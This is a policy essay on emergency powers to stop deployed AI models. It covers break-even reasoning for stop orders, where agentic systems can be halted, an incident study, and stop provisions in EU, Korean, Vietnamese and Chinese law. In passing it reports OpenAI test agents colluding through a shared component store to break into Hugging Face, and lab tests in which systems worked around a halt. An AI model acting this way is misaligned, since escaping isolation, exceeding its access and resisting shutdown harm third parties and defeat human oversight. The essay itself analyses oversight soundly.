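# Emergency powers to stop AI deployments, and whether their limits encourage evasion

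## What an emergency stop is and who oversees AI deployment

An emergency stop power is the authority to make a developer suspend, restrict or withdraw a deployed AI model at once, before a full hearing. A stop order is a single use of that power against a named model or service. Regulators of aircraft, mines and food hold such powers, but AI law has few. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments (laws, international agreements and company policies) and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. In his reading, no AI-specific instrument in the United States lets anyone halt a running system. Most bodies that oversee AI can advise, investigate or fine.

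Whether more of these bodies should have the power to stop a model depends partly on how others respond. Developers and users may organize their activities to avoid the authority of a body that has this power, but if the body lacks it, someone else may stop the model instead.

### Models, weights and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, and they usually base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's transparency law for large AI developers, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. A developer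 can tell before training whether a model will cross a fixed threshold, but the number becomes outdated, and California has told its Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. A comparison with the most advanced models stays current but is harder to apply in advance.

Under California's definition, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving an outsider access mainly for evaluation does not count, nor does the developer's own in-house use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A power to stop only deployed models probably would not have covered them.

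The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" to mean keeping an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Disabling a system that deployers already have falls under "recall". A stop order against a model in use is therefore closer to a recall under the Act, even though in ordinary English a company that takes down a model "withdraws" it.

How much a stop order can achieve depends on where the model's weights are. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider or a contractor controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the weights never leave those servers (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The provider can therefore cut off all users within hours.

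When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy the files. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on these "open-weight" models, treats this access as permanent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can also remove the safeguards fairly easily. A regulator can order the developer to take down its download page, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

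*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. It also notes that in 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on one test of biological troubleshooting knowledge. Even if an order stops a hosted frontier model, people may therefore be able to download a comparable one within months.

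### Approval, stop, penalty and a developer's own decision

A food recall shows how easily people confuse a stop order with similar measures, such as a recommended or voluntary recall. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that raw cheddar from Raw Farm, a Californian dairy, was the likely source of an *E. coli* outbreak. The log in the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026) records that by 15 March the agency had recommended that the firm take its raw cheese off the market, and the firm had declined. By 30 March the agency had repeated the recommendation and received no answer. On 2 April the firm voluntarily recalled the cheese, while disputing that it had caused the outbreak.

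The FDA never issued an order, though it had the power to. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026) sets out the steps. The agency must first find a reasonable probability that the food breaks the safety or labelling rules and that exposure to it will cause serious harm or death. It must then offer the firm a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the firm refuses, the agency can order it to stop distributing the food immediately, and a hearing follows within two days. Congress created this power in 2011, and the FDA has used it once, in 2018, against supplements containing contaminated kratom, a plant product.

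An emergency stop is an order to cease distributing a model that has already been released. Pre-release approval is a rule that nobody may deploy a model until a body has agreed. Most countries regulate medicines this way. An approval rule keeps the product off the market while officials decide, whereas a stop power leaves it on the market until they have enough evidence to act.

A later penalty punishes past conduct but does not by itself take a system out of use, as an emergency stop does. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, with immediate effect, and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The newsletter techieray reports that the fine was annulled on appeal in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds.

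The last of the four is a developer's own decision to withdraw a model or hold it back. In September 2026, without an order from any outside body, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Raw Farm's recall was also formally the firm's own decision, but a regulator that could have ordered it had asked twice, and members of Congress were pressing both the firm and the regulator. It is hard to say whether the recall happened because of the firm's own judgment or the regulator's unused power. Counts of stop orders are hard to interpret for the same reason. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for fiscal 2024 reports no orders, which could mean that the power has little effect or that firms comply before the agency needs to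 use it.

### From trigger to review

A stop order's trigger is the finding or evidence that the law requires before the order can be issued. In the food statute the trigger is a probability, which lets the agency act early. When the FDA first advised Raw Farm, officials had interviewed three of the seven known patients. All three had eaten the cheese, but no cheese had tested positive. Congress evidently expected orders based on such evidence, since it requires the FDA to report any recall it orders without a confirming test. The last known illness had begun on 20 February, so the firm's refusal in March added no known cases, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

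A provisional order is a stop order based on preliminary evidence that lapses unless the body confirms it. The food order is similar in that the agency must decide after the hearing whether to continue, change or cancel it, but the FDA's description of the procedure includes no deadline after which it expires. That hearing is a form of review after the fact, meaning a hearing or court case held once the order is in force. Under this kind of review, the developer makes its case after its product has been shut down.

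Officials who have no stop power made for AI sometimes use a borrowed power, one that lawmakers wrote for another purpose. Italy, for example, restricted ChatGPT under data-protection law. Under export-control law, the US Commerce Department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. Rozenshtein notes that the department had done so before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The conditions for using a borrowed power come from the original law and may have little to do with whether a model is safe.

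The popular phrase "kill switch" can mean either a developer's technical ability to shut down its model or an official's legal authority to make the developer do so. Perez argues that the switch is the smaller part of the problem. The law also has to specify who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts when the parties disagree.

He tested the idea on about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly the technical means for vehicles, robots and autonomous agents. Judging whether someone could have stopped a system when nobody did is guesswork, even under a protocol fixed in advance, so the pattern is more reliable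 than the exact shares. If the pattern is right, new legal powers would help most with harms that somebody already has the means to interrupt.

### Who oversees deployment

An oversight body is any regulator, ministry or company board whose job includes judging whether a deployment is safe. Some are public, and others are safety boards, which are committees inside or attached to an AI company that review its releases. The important difference is whether a body can advise, veto or order. Advice is not binding, while a veto blocks a model's release for as long as the body objects, so it works only before release. An order compels someone to act and can apply to a model already in use.

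OpenAI has had both an advisory body and one with veto power over releases. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which rates risks and sends recommendations to management, and a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which can delay a major release until the company has dealt with the safety concerns. Accounts of the committee's power differ. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), its four members have the authority to halt releases. In the version SecurityWeek carried, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said it could "request delays", which would amount to advice unless management had to grant them. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

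California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives information. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to it within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law gives the office no power to have a model switched off. The law was a compromise that favored transparency over regulatory control, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

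The federal review of new models set up by President Trump's June 2026 executive order is advisory too. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model, and the order rules out turning the review into compulsory licensing. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a developer that opts out faces no penalty. But the government is also a large customer, so its wishes may weigh more than the text suggests, and its advice can work like a veto. Also in June, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. According to Perez, it complied under protest.

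### Why the question became practical in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to force the suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July. Neither the suspension nor the defence against the intrusion rested on a law made for AI. Within days of the intrusion becoming public, two members of Congress had introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* names further bills from September. Also in September, California governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to require a kill switch. He had vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to build one. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw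 at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

### Substitution and avoidance

Substitution means someone else makes the stop decision because the responsible body cannot. Avoidance means a developer or user changes location, reviewer or legal category to escape a body that can stop them. Both are defined by their causes, so it is harder than it seems to establish that either has happened.

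Hugging Face's own staff and software detected and shut out OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. No regulator acted, but this is a poor example of substitution because a company under attack would defend itself under any law. Newsom's position is a better example, although he has only proposed substitution. In November 2026 he released recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown, and said that California was filling a vacuum left by Washington, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

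Avoidance needs the same caution, because it means moving out of a stop power's reach in response to that power. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security firm Guardrail Technologies, objected in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that bad actors can run open or foreign copies that no US order can reach. That is true, and it limits what any stop power can do. But someone who was already running an open copy has not avoided the power, and people also choose open-weight models to save money or keep their data private.

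If governments often stop models by borrowing powers meant for other purposes, that is a reason to give the responsible body its own power. The model will be stopped either way, and it is better stopped by a body with technical staff, a stated trigger and a duty to hear the developer. Days before the suspension of his company's models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a government power to block dangerous deployments, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government instead used a borrowed power, in a letter that Rozenshtein calls "standardless". The argument for a dedicated power assumes that a borrowed one works less well, which will not always be true.

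A drawback of giving a body the power to stop AI deployments is that its orders may drive users to models that nobody can stop. Each user who switches reduces the protection the order was meant to provide, and if enough switch, the order could leave the public worse off than no order at all. The extent of the harm depends on what alternatives users have.

Both claims can be true, and the limits on a power connect them. Suppose a legislature lets a regulator stop only hosted models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. This limit spares smaller developers, but it leaves a class of models that the regulator cannot stop, where others may feel obliged to act. It also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to stay just under it. Lowering the threshold shrinks the class of models the regulator cannot stop but exposes more developers to mistaken orders. It does not help with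 models that run abroad, which no single legislature can bring under its regulator's authority.

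## When a quick stop prevents harm and when it does not

Stopping a dangerous model early prevents more harm than stopping it late. But officials who act early know less, so they will sometimes stop a safe model. How sure they should be before acting depends on how much harm that mistake does compared with leaving a dangerous model running.

### The break-even calculation

An oversight body with preliminary evidence against a model can issue a stop order now, or it can investigate fully and stop the model later if the evidence holds up.

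If the model really is harmful, both routes end with it stopped, and the quick order only changes what happens in the ΔT days between the two stops. On each of those days, the model would have done harm h. The order prevents a share r of that harm, since some continues through copies or actions already under way. The order also causes a daily loss, c, because people can no longer use the model for ordinary work. Its net benefit is therefore rh − c per day, or (rh − c)ΔT in total.

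If the model is harmless, a full investigation would have cleared it and it would have stayed in use. The quick order then causes a loss of c a day until a review lifts it D days later, for a total of cD.

Officials don't know which case they are in. If p is the probability that the model is harmful, the order pays on average when

p(rh − c)ΔT > (1 − p)cD

The break-even probability, above which it makes sense to act, is cD divided by the sum of cD and (rh − c)ΔT.

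Here is an invented example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Harm per day if the model is harmful | $500 million |
| c | Cost of the stop per day | $20 million |
| ΔT | Days saved over the slow route | 10 |
| D | Days a mistaken stop lasts | 19 |

Nineteen days is how long the suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted in June 2026. The other values don't come from any real case.

If the order prevents 80% of the harm, stopping a harmful model saves $380 million a day after costs, or $3.8 billion over ten days. A mistaken order costs $380 million in total, so one justified order saves as much as ten mistaken ones cost. An order therefore breaks even when the probability that the model is harmful is one in eleven, or about 9%. If the order prevents only half of the harm, the break-even probability is about 14%.

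Now suppose a quick review lifts a mistaken order after 5 days instead of 19:

| Share of harm the order reaches | Break-even p, 19-day mistake | Break-even p, 5-day mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 9% | about 2.6% |
| 50% | about 14% | about 4.2% |

Without a faster review, the order would have to come 38 days ahead of the slow route, instead of ten, to lower the threshold this far. Quick review therefore matters as much as a quick order, although most of the public argument is about how fast officials can shut off a model. A legislature that wants its regulator to act on thin evidence should pay for staff who can hear the developer's case within days. The review must also be good, because a hurried one may put a dangerous model back into service.

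Officials can also order less than a full stop. Suppose that disabling one capability, such as running code, would prevent half of the harm but cost users only $5 million a day. If a mistaken order lasts 19 days, the break-even probability is under 4%. The partial measure is better than a full stop until p reaches about 17%. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would also allow partial measures. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could first tell a company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable a capability, and any order would have to be proportionate to the danger.

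### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures all harm in dollars, including deaths and other irreversible losses. A regulator could account for this by making h very large, but then almost any suspicion would justify an order. With h at $50 billion a day and the other values unchanged, the formula justifies an order once the probability of harm reaches about one in a thousand. Few people could rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster for any frontier model, so a regulator following the formula would stop them all. This is one reason for a law to require a specific finding before an order, not just an estimate of expected harm.

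This analysis also leaves out deterrence. A developer that knows officials can stop its model may test it more carefully before release, which is a benefit even if officials never issue an order. The developer may also be less willing to tell officials about problems.

The formula covers a single order, but a regulator uses its power repeatedly. A regulator that always acted at the 9% line would be wrong ten times out of eleven and probably wouldn't keep the power for long. Mistaken orders also push customers towards models the regulator can't reach, which lowers r for the next order.

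Finally, the cost of a mistaken stop may continue after the stop ends. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to sources that Perez cites. The blowout itself may have caused some of this. Still, multiplying a daily cost by the length of the stop can understate the damage, especially for a small developer whose customers don't come back.

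### Where someone can halt a running system

The share of harm that an order reaches, r, depends on where the order takes effect. If one company controls all the data centres that run a hosted chatbot, an order to that company can stop the chatbot everywhere. The number of data centres is then a minor problem, although The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that there is no single plug to pull because AI companies run their systems across many data centres with backups.

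An agentic system is harder to stop. This is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as browsers, payment accounts and other software. The model chooses the next action, and a separate program carries it out, often on another company's servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt such a system:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
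|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and outside services | Deployer, the business using the model | Other tools and routes the program can try |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | The chance to restart the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with requests already sent |
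| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already sold, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has changed elsewhere |

His list isn't exhaustive. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Cutting off their access to that store would have been another way to interrupt them.

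An order binds only the company that receives it, which is the main difficulty for a regulator. The model provider can stop answering the agent's requests, but it can't cancel a payment that the deployer's program has already sent. Shutting down the deployer's program doesn't stop other businesses from using the same model. An authority that wants to stop the whole activity may need several companies, possibly in several countries, to act in the right order. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers of a particular deployment, the processors or the power supply.

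Voluntary cooperation can partly make up for the limits of emergency powers. Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008, had no single owner who could be ordered to stop it. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the businesses that register web addresses worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez therefore proposes a plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every company whose help a stop would need. That seems sensible for a large deployment with known suppliers, but it would be much harder for an agent that picks its tools as it goes.

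A capable system might also work around a halt. Laboratory tests have produced this behaviour, though in contrived situations. Perez proposes putting the controls outside the agent. The model only produces text, and the surrounding program turns that text into action, so a company can revoke the program's passwords or cut its connection whatever the model writes.

Stopping an agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages or changing records. If an agent does most of its damage in the first hour, r is low even when the order works perfectly. Legislators can raise r in advance by slowing down the actions that are hardest to reverse. Perez suggests holding certain transfers before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable for a time, so that a stop during the delay can prevent the loss. Because the delay also affects harmless transactions,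 he would limit it to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait.

### Released weights

A stop order has least effect on a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies that people have already downloaded keep running. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, argues that a switch "assumes a central point of control that AI deployment does not have". He is right about released weights, but the claim is too broad because hosted models do have a central point of control.

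In the invented example, suppose copies of the model continue most of the harmful activity, so an order stops only 10% of it. The break-even probability rises from 9% to about 56%, so officials should act only if they think the model is more likely harmful than not. If an order stops less than 4% of the activity, it isn't worthwhile even when officials are certain the model is harmful, because the daily cost of the stop exceeds the harm it prevents.

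Copies also reduce the cost of a stop, since legitimate users can run them too. If the cost falls to $5 million a day and the order can still prevent 10% of the harm, the break-even probability drops back to about 17%. An order against a widely copied model may therefore prevent little harm even when it costs little.

A stop order may still prevent some of the harm, because most people download large models from a few popular sites or use a company that hosts them. Courts have used such concentration before. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the European Court of Justice held that a search engine could have to remove links to a page from searches for a person's name, even where the page itself was lawful and stayed online. This made the information harder to find. An order to model-hosting services could similarly cut off casual users, but it would do little against a determined attacker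 who already has the files.

Even when one company holds all the known copies, officials may not be able to confirm that it has deleted them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage app company, to delete models it had built with users' facial data. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. An outsider can't easily check such a statement, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derived model hard to recognize.

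For these models, the decision to release matters most. An emergency power that applies only from deployment takes effect after the developer has given up most of its control, and issuing orders faster won't restore that control.

### Customers who depend on the model

When customers rely on a model, stopping it does more damage, and an order to stop it can also prevent a smaller share of the model's harm. If a hospital can't work without the model, officials have a reason to leave part of the service running, or to wait while the hospital finds a replacement.

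Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a sudden stop could disrupt businesses' workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expected smaller companies to suffer more, since they are more likely to depend on the same frontier models. Both men's companies sell security products, but the concern is reasonable. Senator Rand Paul raised a related concern in September 2026, when he objected to fast-tracking a bill that would require kill switches. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

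Exempting small products from the duty to build a switch doesn't protect the people who use them when those products depend on a frontier model. If the prescription software sends its requests to such a model, an order to stop the model also leaves the doctor without the software, even though the law exempts it.

Backups help more. Anadolu Agency reports that the House bill could require developers to move dependent services to another system or an earlier version of the model. This makes a stop less disruptive, provided the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water running. These preparations take money and time, but they make it easier for officials to act on uncertain evidence.

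### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

The formula shows what officials would need to know. Perez's incident study is the best available evidence on what happens now. He used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. After he excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

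In 972 of the cases, or 80%, there was no stop. Perez didn't count it as a stop when a company withdrew its product after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case still counts as no stop.

Something did interrupt the system in the other 241 incidents:

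| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Agency orders, the closest match to an emergency stop power, ended fewer than 5% of all the incidents. Automatic cut-offs, the closest match to a literal kill switch, were even rarer.

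Perez examined whether a stop had been feasible in the 972 incidents without one. He classified none as impossible to stop in principle. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In 506, the necessary legal or institutional authority was missing, and in 126, the necessary technology was. The 340 unused stops suggest that a new power would not be enough to solve the problem, because the people who hold it also have to notice the danger and decide to act.

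The balance between legal and technical obstacles reverses for agentic systems, where only 5 cases lacked the authority for a stop and 30 lacked the technical means. Physical harms were similar, with 13 cases lacking the authority and 51 lacking the means.

Applying the agentic result directly to frontier models would be a stretch. Of the 30 systems without the technical means, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. The comparison also wasn't among the hypotheses Perez had registered in advance.

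The reliability of the classifications varies. The two language models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Much of the disagreement on feasibility came from cases where an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. A coder could reasonably classify such a case either as having an available stop or as lacking the authority to require one. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and judged some cases himself. He also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5, so the two models evidently made the same mistake in some cases.

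The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the coders to treat AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasoned that victims mainly lack a right to have the content removed and a way to enforce that right across borders. But he also noted that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. A reader who gives that more weight would call many of these gaps technical.

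Perez tested the convention by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement between the coders. The legal share then fell from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how the cases were reassigned. This test understates the convention's effect, because the coders had often applied it themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share to about 41%. That probably overcorrects, since many deepfake victims do lack a legal remedy, but it shows that the claim that the gap is mostly legal depends on how one classifies deepfakes.

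The finding that most harmful systems go unstopped is more reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 83% involved no stop. But the database records things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a quiet stop that prevented any harm. The 80% figure therefore describes only reported incidents and doesn't measure how often people stop dangerous AI systems in general.

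The study also can't show in how many of the 506 cases an emergency power over frontier models would have helped. Many involved a particular image, fraud or biased score. Shutting down a general-purpose model used by millions would usually be the wrong response to such a case. A right to have the content removed or the decision reviewed would help the victim more.

### The objection that government acts too late

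Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a government order would arrive in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use a kill-switch law immediately against cyber intrusions.

The July intrusion supports his argument. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. Until then, no official could have known which company to order to stop, and by then Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

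Reporting rules leave gaps of similar length. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare several deadlines in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger to life is the shortest, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers can report sooner, but an authority that depends on these deadlines may hear about an attack after it has ended. By then, a stop order prevents harm only if the attack is likely to continue or happen again.

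Zhang and colleagues put more weight on prevention. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The comparison is fair for an attack that takes minutes, but buildings generally need both, which suggests keeping emergency powers as well.

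Supporters of the House bill can reply that, besides authorizing government orders, it would require developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A company with these controls can use them within minutes, without waiting for a government order. The government could issue an order only after a defined incident, but that order would matter if the company refused to act or disagreed about the danger. It could also stop a harm that lasts for weeks, such as a fraud campaign, even if it came days after the harm began.

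This reply has merit, but making it means conceding Thierer's point about fast attacks. In those cases, protection comes mainly from the duty to build controls, and the power to issue orders adds little. One could then ask why the government needs that power at all. Senator John Kennedy's bill, which Paul blocked, would require developers to install a switch but let them decide whether to use it, A News reports.

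But a developer and the public stand to lose different amounts. Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer would bear the whole loss from a stop but only a tenth of the harm. With an 80% reach and a 19-day mistake, its break-even probability would be about 66%, while the public's is 9%. Between those figures, the developer would rationally keep running a model that the public would want stopped. Liability for damage and concern for its reputation would narrow the gap. Some developers have also held back models without an order, so they don't always follow this arithmetic. Still, it explains why someone other than the developer might need the authority to order a stop, even if the developer is nearly always faster.

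Thierer also objects that a legal requirement creates "a sort of false baseline of safety", and that companies will meet it and then stop, "as opposed to competing on safety". Guccione also expects the rules to set an emergency baseline, but he sees that as a benefit. Who is right depends on what companies already do. Perez found that no frontier developer's published safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. A legal minimum for halting running models would therefore require more than the companies have publicly promised, so there is little existing effort for it to weaken.

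Thierer supports his case with American delivery drones, which he believes fell behind because of years of approvals and paperwork. That example argues against pre-release approval. A stop power causes little delay unless officials use it or developers hold back for fear that they will. His concern about a legal minimum is more plausible where customers can't tell a safer model from one that merely complies, because they then give a company no credit for doing more than the law requires.

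## Legal powers to stop AI models, in force and proposed

Perez found a binding stopping requirement in seven instruments: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. All but the Californian law let a public authority order some kind of halt. The Californian law, which has little to do with emergencies, requires a provider to revoke a business's licence within 96 hours if the business alters the licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made.

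The count depends on what Perez treats as a stop. He includes orders to end a legal violation if obeying them might force a company to stop offering its system. He excludes borrowed powers and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas vehicle code, which requires the state to suspend or restrict a driverless vehicle that is unsafe to operate.

He also points out that only three of the seven (the EU Act, the older Korean act and Vietnam's law) provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service, cutting off a flow of information or ending a licence. This difference matters more for an agent running on a customer's own servers than for a hosted chatbot.

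### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can act against AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool, while the European Commission can act against the general-purpose models those products are built on.

Under article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act tells the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be much shorter than the maximum of 15 working days. That maximum is three weeks, longer than the whole suspension of Claude Fable 5. Even in urgent cases, the authority can ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself only if the company fails to take adequate action first.

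Under Article 82, if a high-risk system meets all the Act's requirements but still turns out to be dangerous, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. Article 83 covers formal faults such as missing technical documents, and an authority can order a recall if the faults persist. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles.

The Commission reviews the measures national authorities take against AI systems. If it agrees that a measure against a non-compliant system was justified, every member state must restrict that system. If the system complied with the Act, the Commission can endorse the measure and propose others, but the other states have no automatic duty to follow. A dangerous system that complied with the Act could therefore be off the market in one country and on sale in another.

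Article 14 also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The right to press it belongs to a person whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system, not to any public official. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and then tell the provider and the authority. Perez objects that the Act sets the order in which companies inform one another but never requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

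The duty to act can also fall on a company that does not control the model. A business that puts its name on a high-risk system becomes its legal provider, with all the duties that brings. The company that trained the model, and may still run it, must then give the new provider information and "reasonably expected technical access". Those obligations mainly concern certifying the product, so they may not help a reseller that needs the model switched off the same day.

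Article 93 is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies directly to general-purpose models, including frontier models. It allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", and it sets no end date for a withdrawal. This gives the Commission more discretion than either American bill would give US officials. It also gives developers little basis for predicting what would get a model withdrawn.

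Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. But each signatory decides for itself whether its risks are acceptable, so the promise adds little when the developer and the public disagree about that.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has had something close to an emergency stop power since 2020. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Officials don't need to show that anyone has broken a rule or been injured.

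Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and none has staff or a procedure dedicated to it. The act also doesn't require companies to build a shutdown mechanism, so an agency might order a company to use one that it doesn't have. The science minister can publish minimum safety measures, including one for emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them.

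Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. Under it, the minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties only after an investigation, and a company that disobeys faces an administrative fine. The new act mentions the older act's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to do it.

Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026. Perez considers it the most complete of the national instruments he examined in how it divides responsibility for stopping AI systems. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail.

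Officials can use this power only after an incident, so it can't prevent the first one. For now, Vietnamese officials can step in earlier against systems that were already running when the law took effect than against new ones. The older systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance, and during that time the authority can suspend any that it judges to pose a risk of serious harm.

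China's rules are mostly about controlling information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Perez describes suspension as the last step, after warnings, public criticism and an order to correct. The provision for serious circumstances seems to let regulators skip some of those steps.

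A second set of Chinese rules, in force since July 2026, covers human-like interactive services such as AI companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Regulators can suspend new registrations and, on the same two grounds as in 2023, order the provider to stop the service. Fines go up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), even when people have been hurt. That amount is negligible for a large company, so losing the service is the more serious penalty.

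Perez finds that existing stop provisions include almost nothing about how a system comes back into use, which is what a developer under a stop order will most want to know.

### The FRONTIER Act

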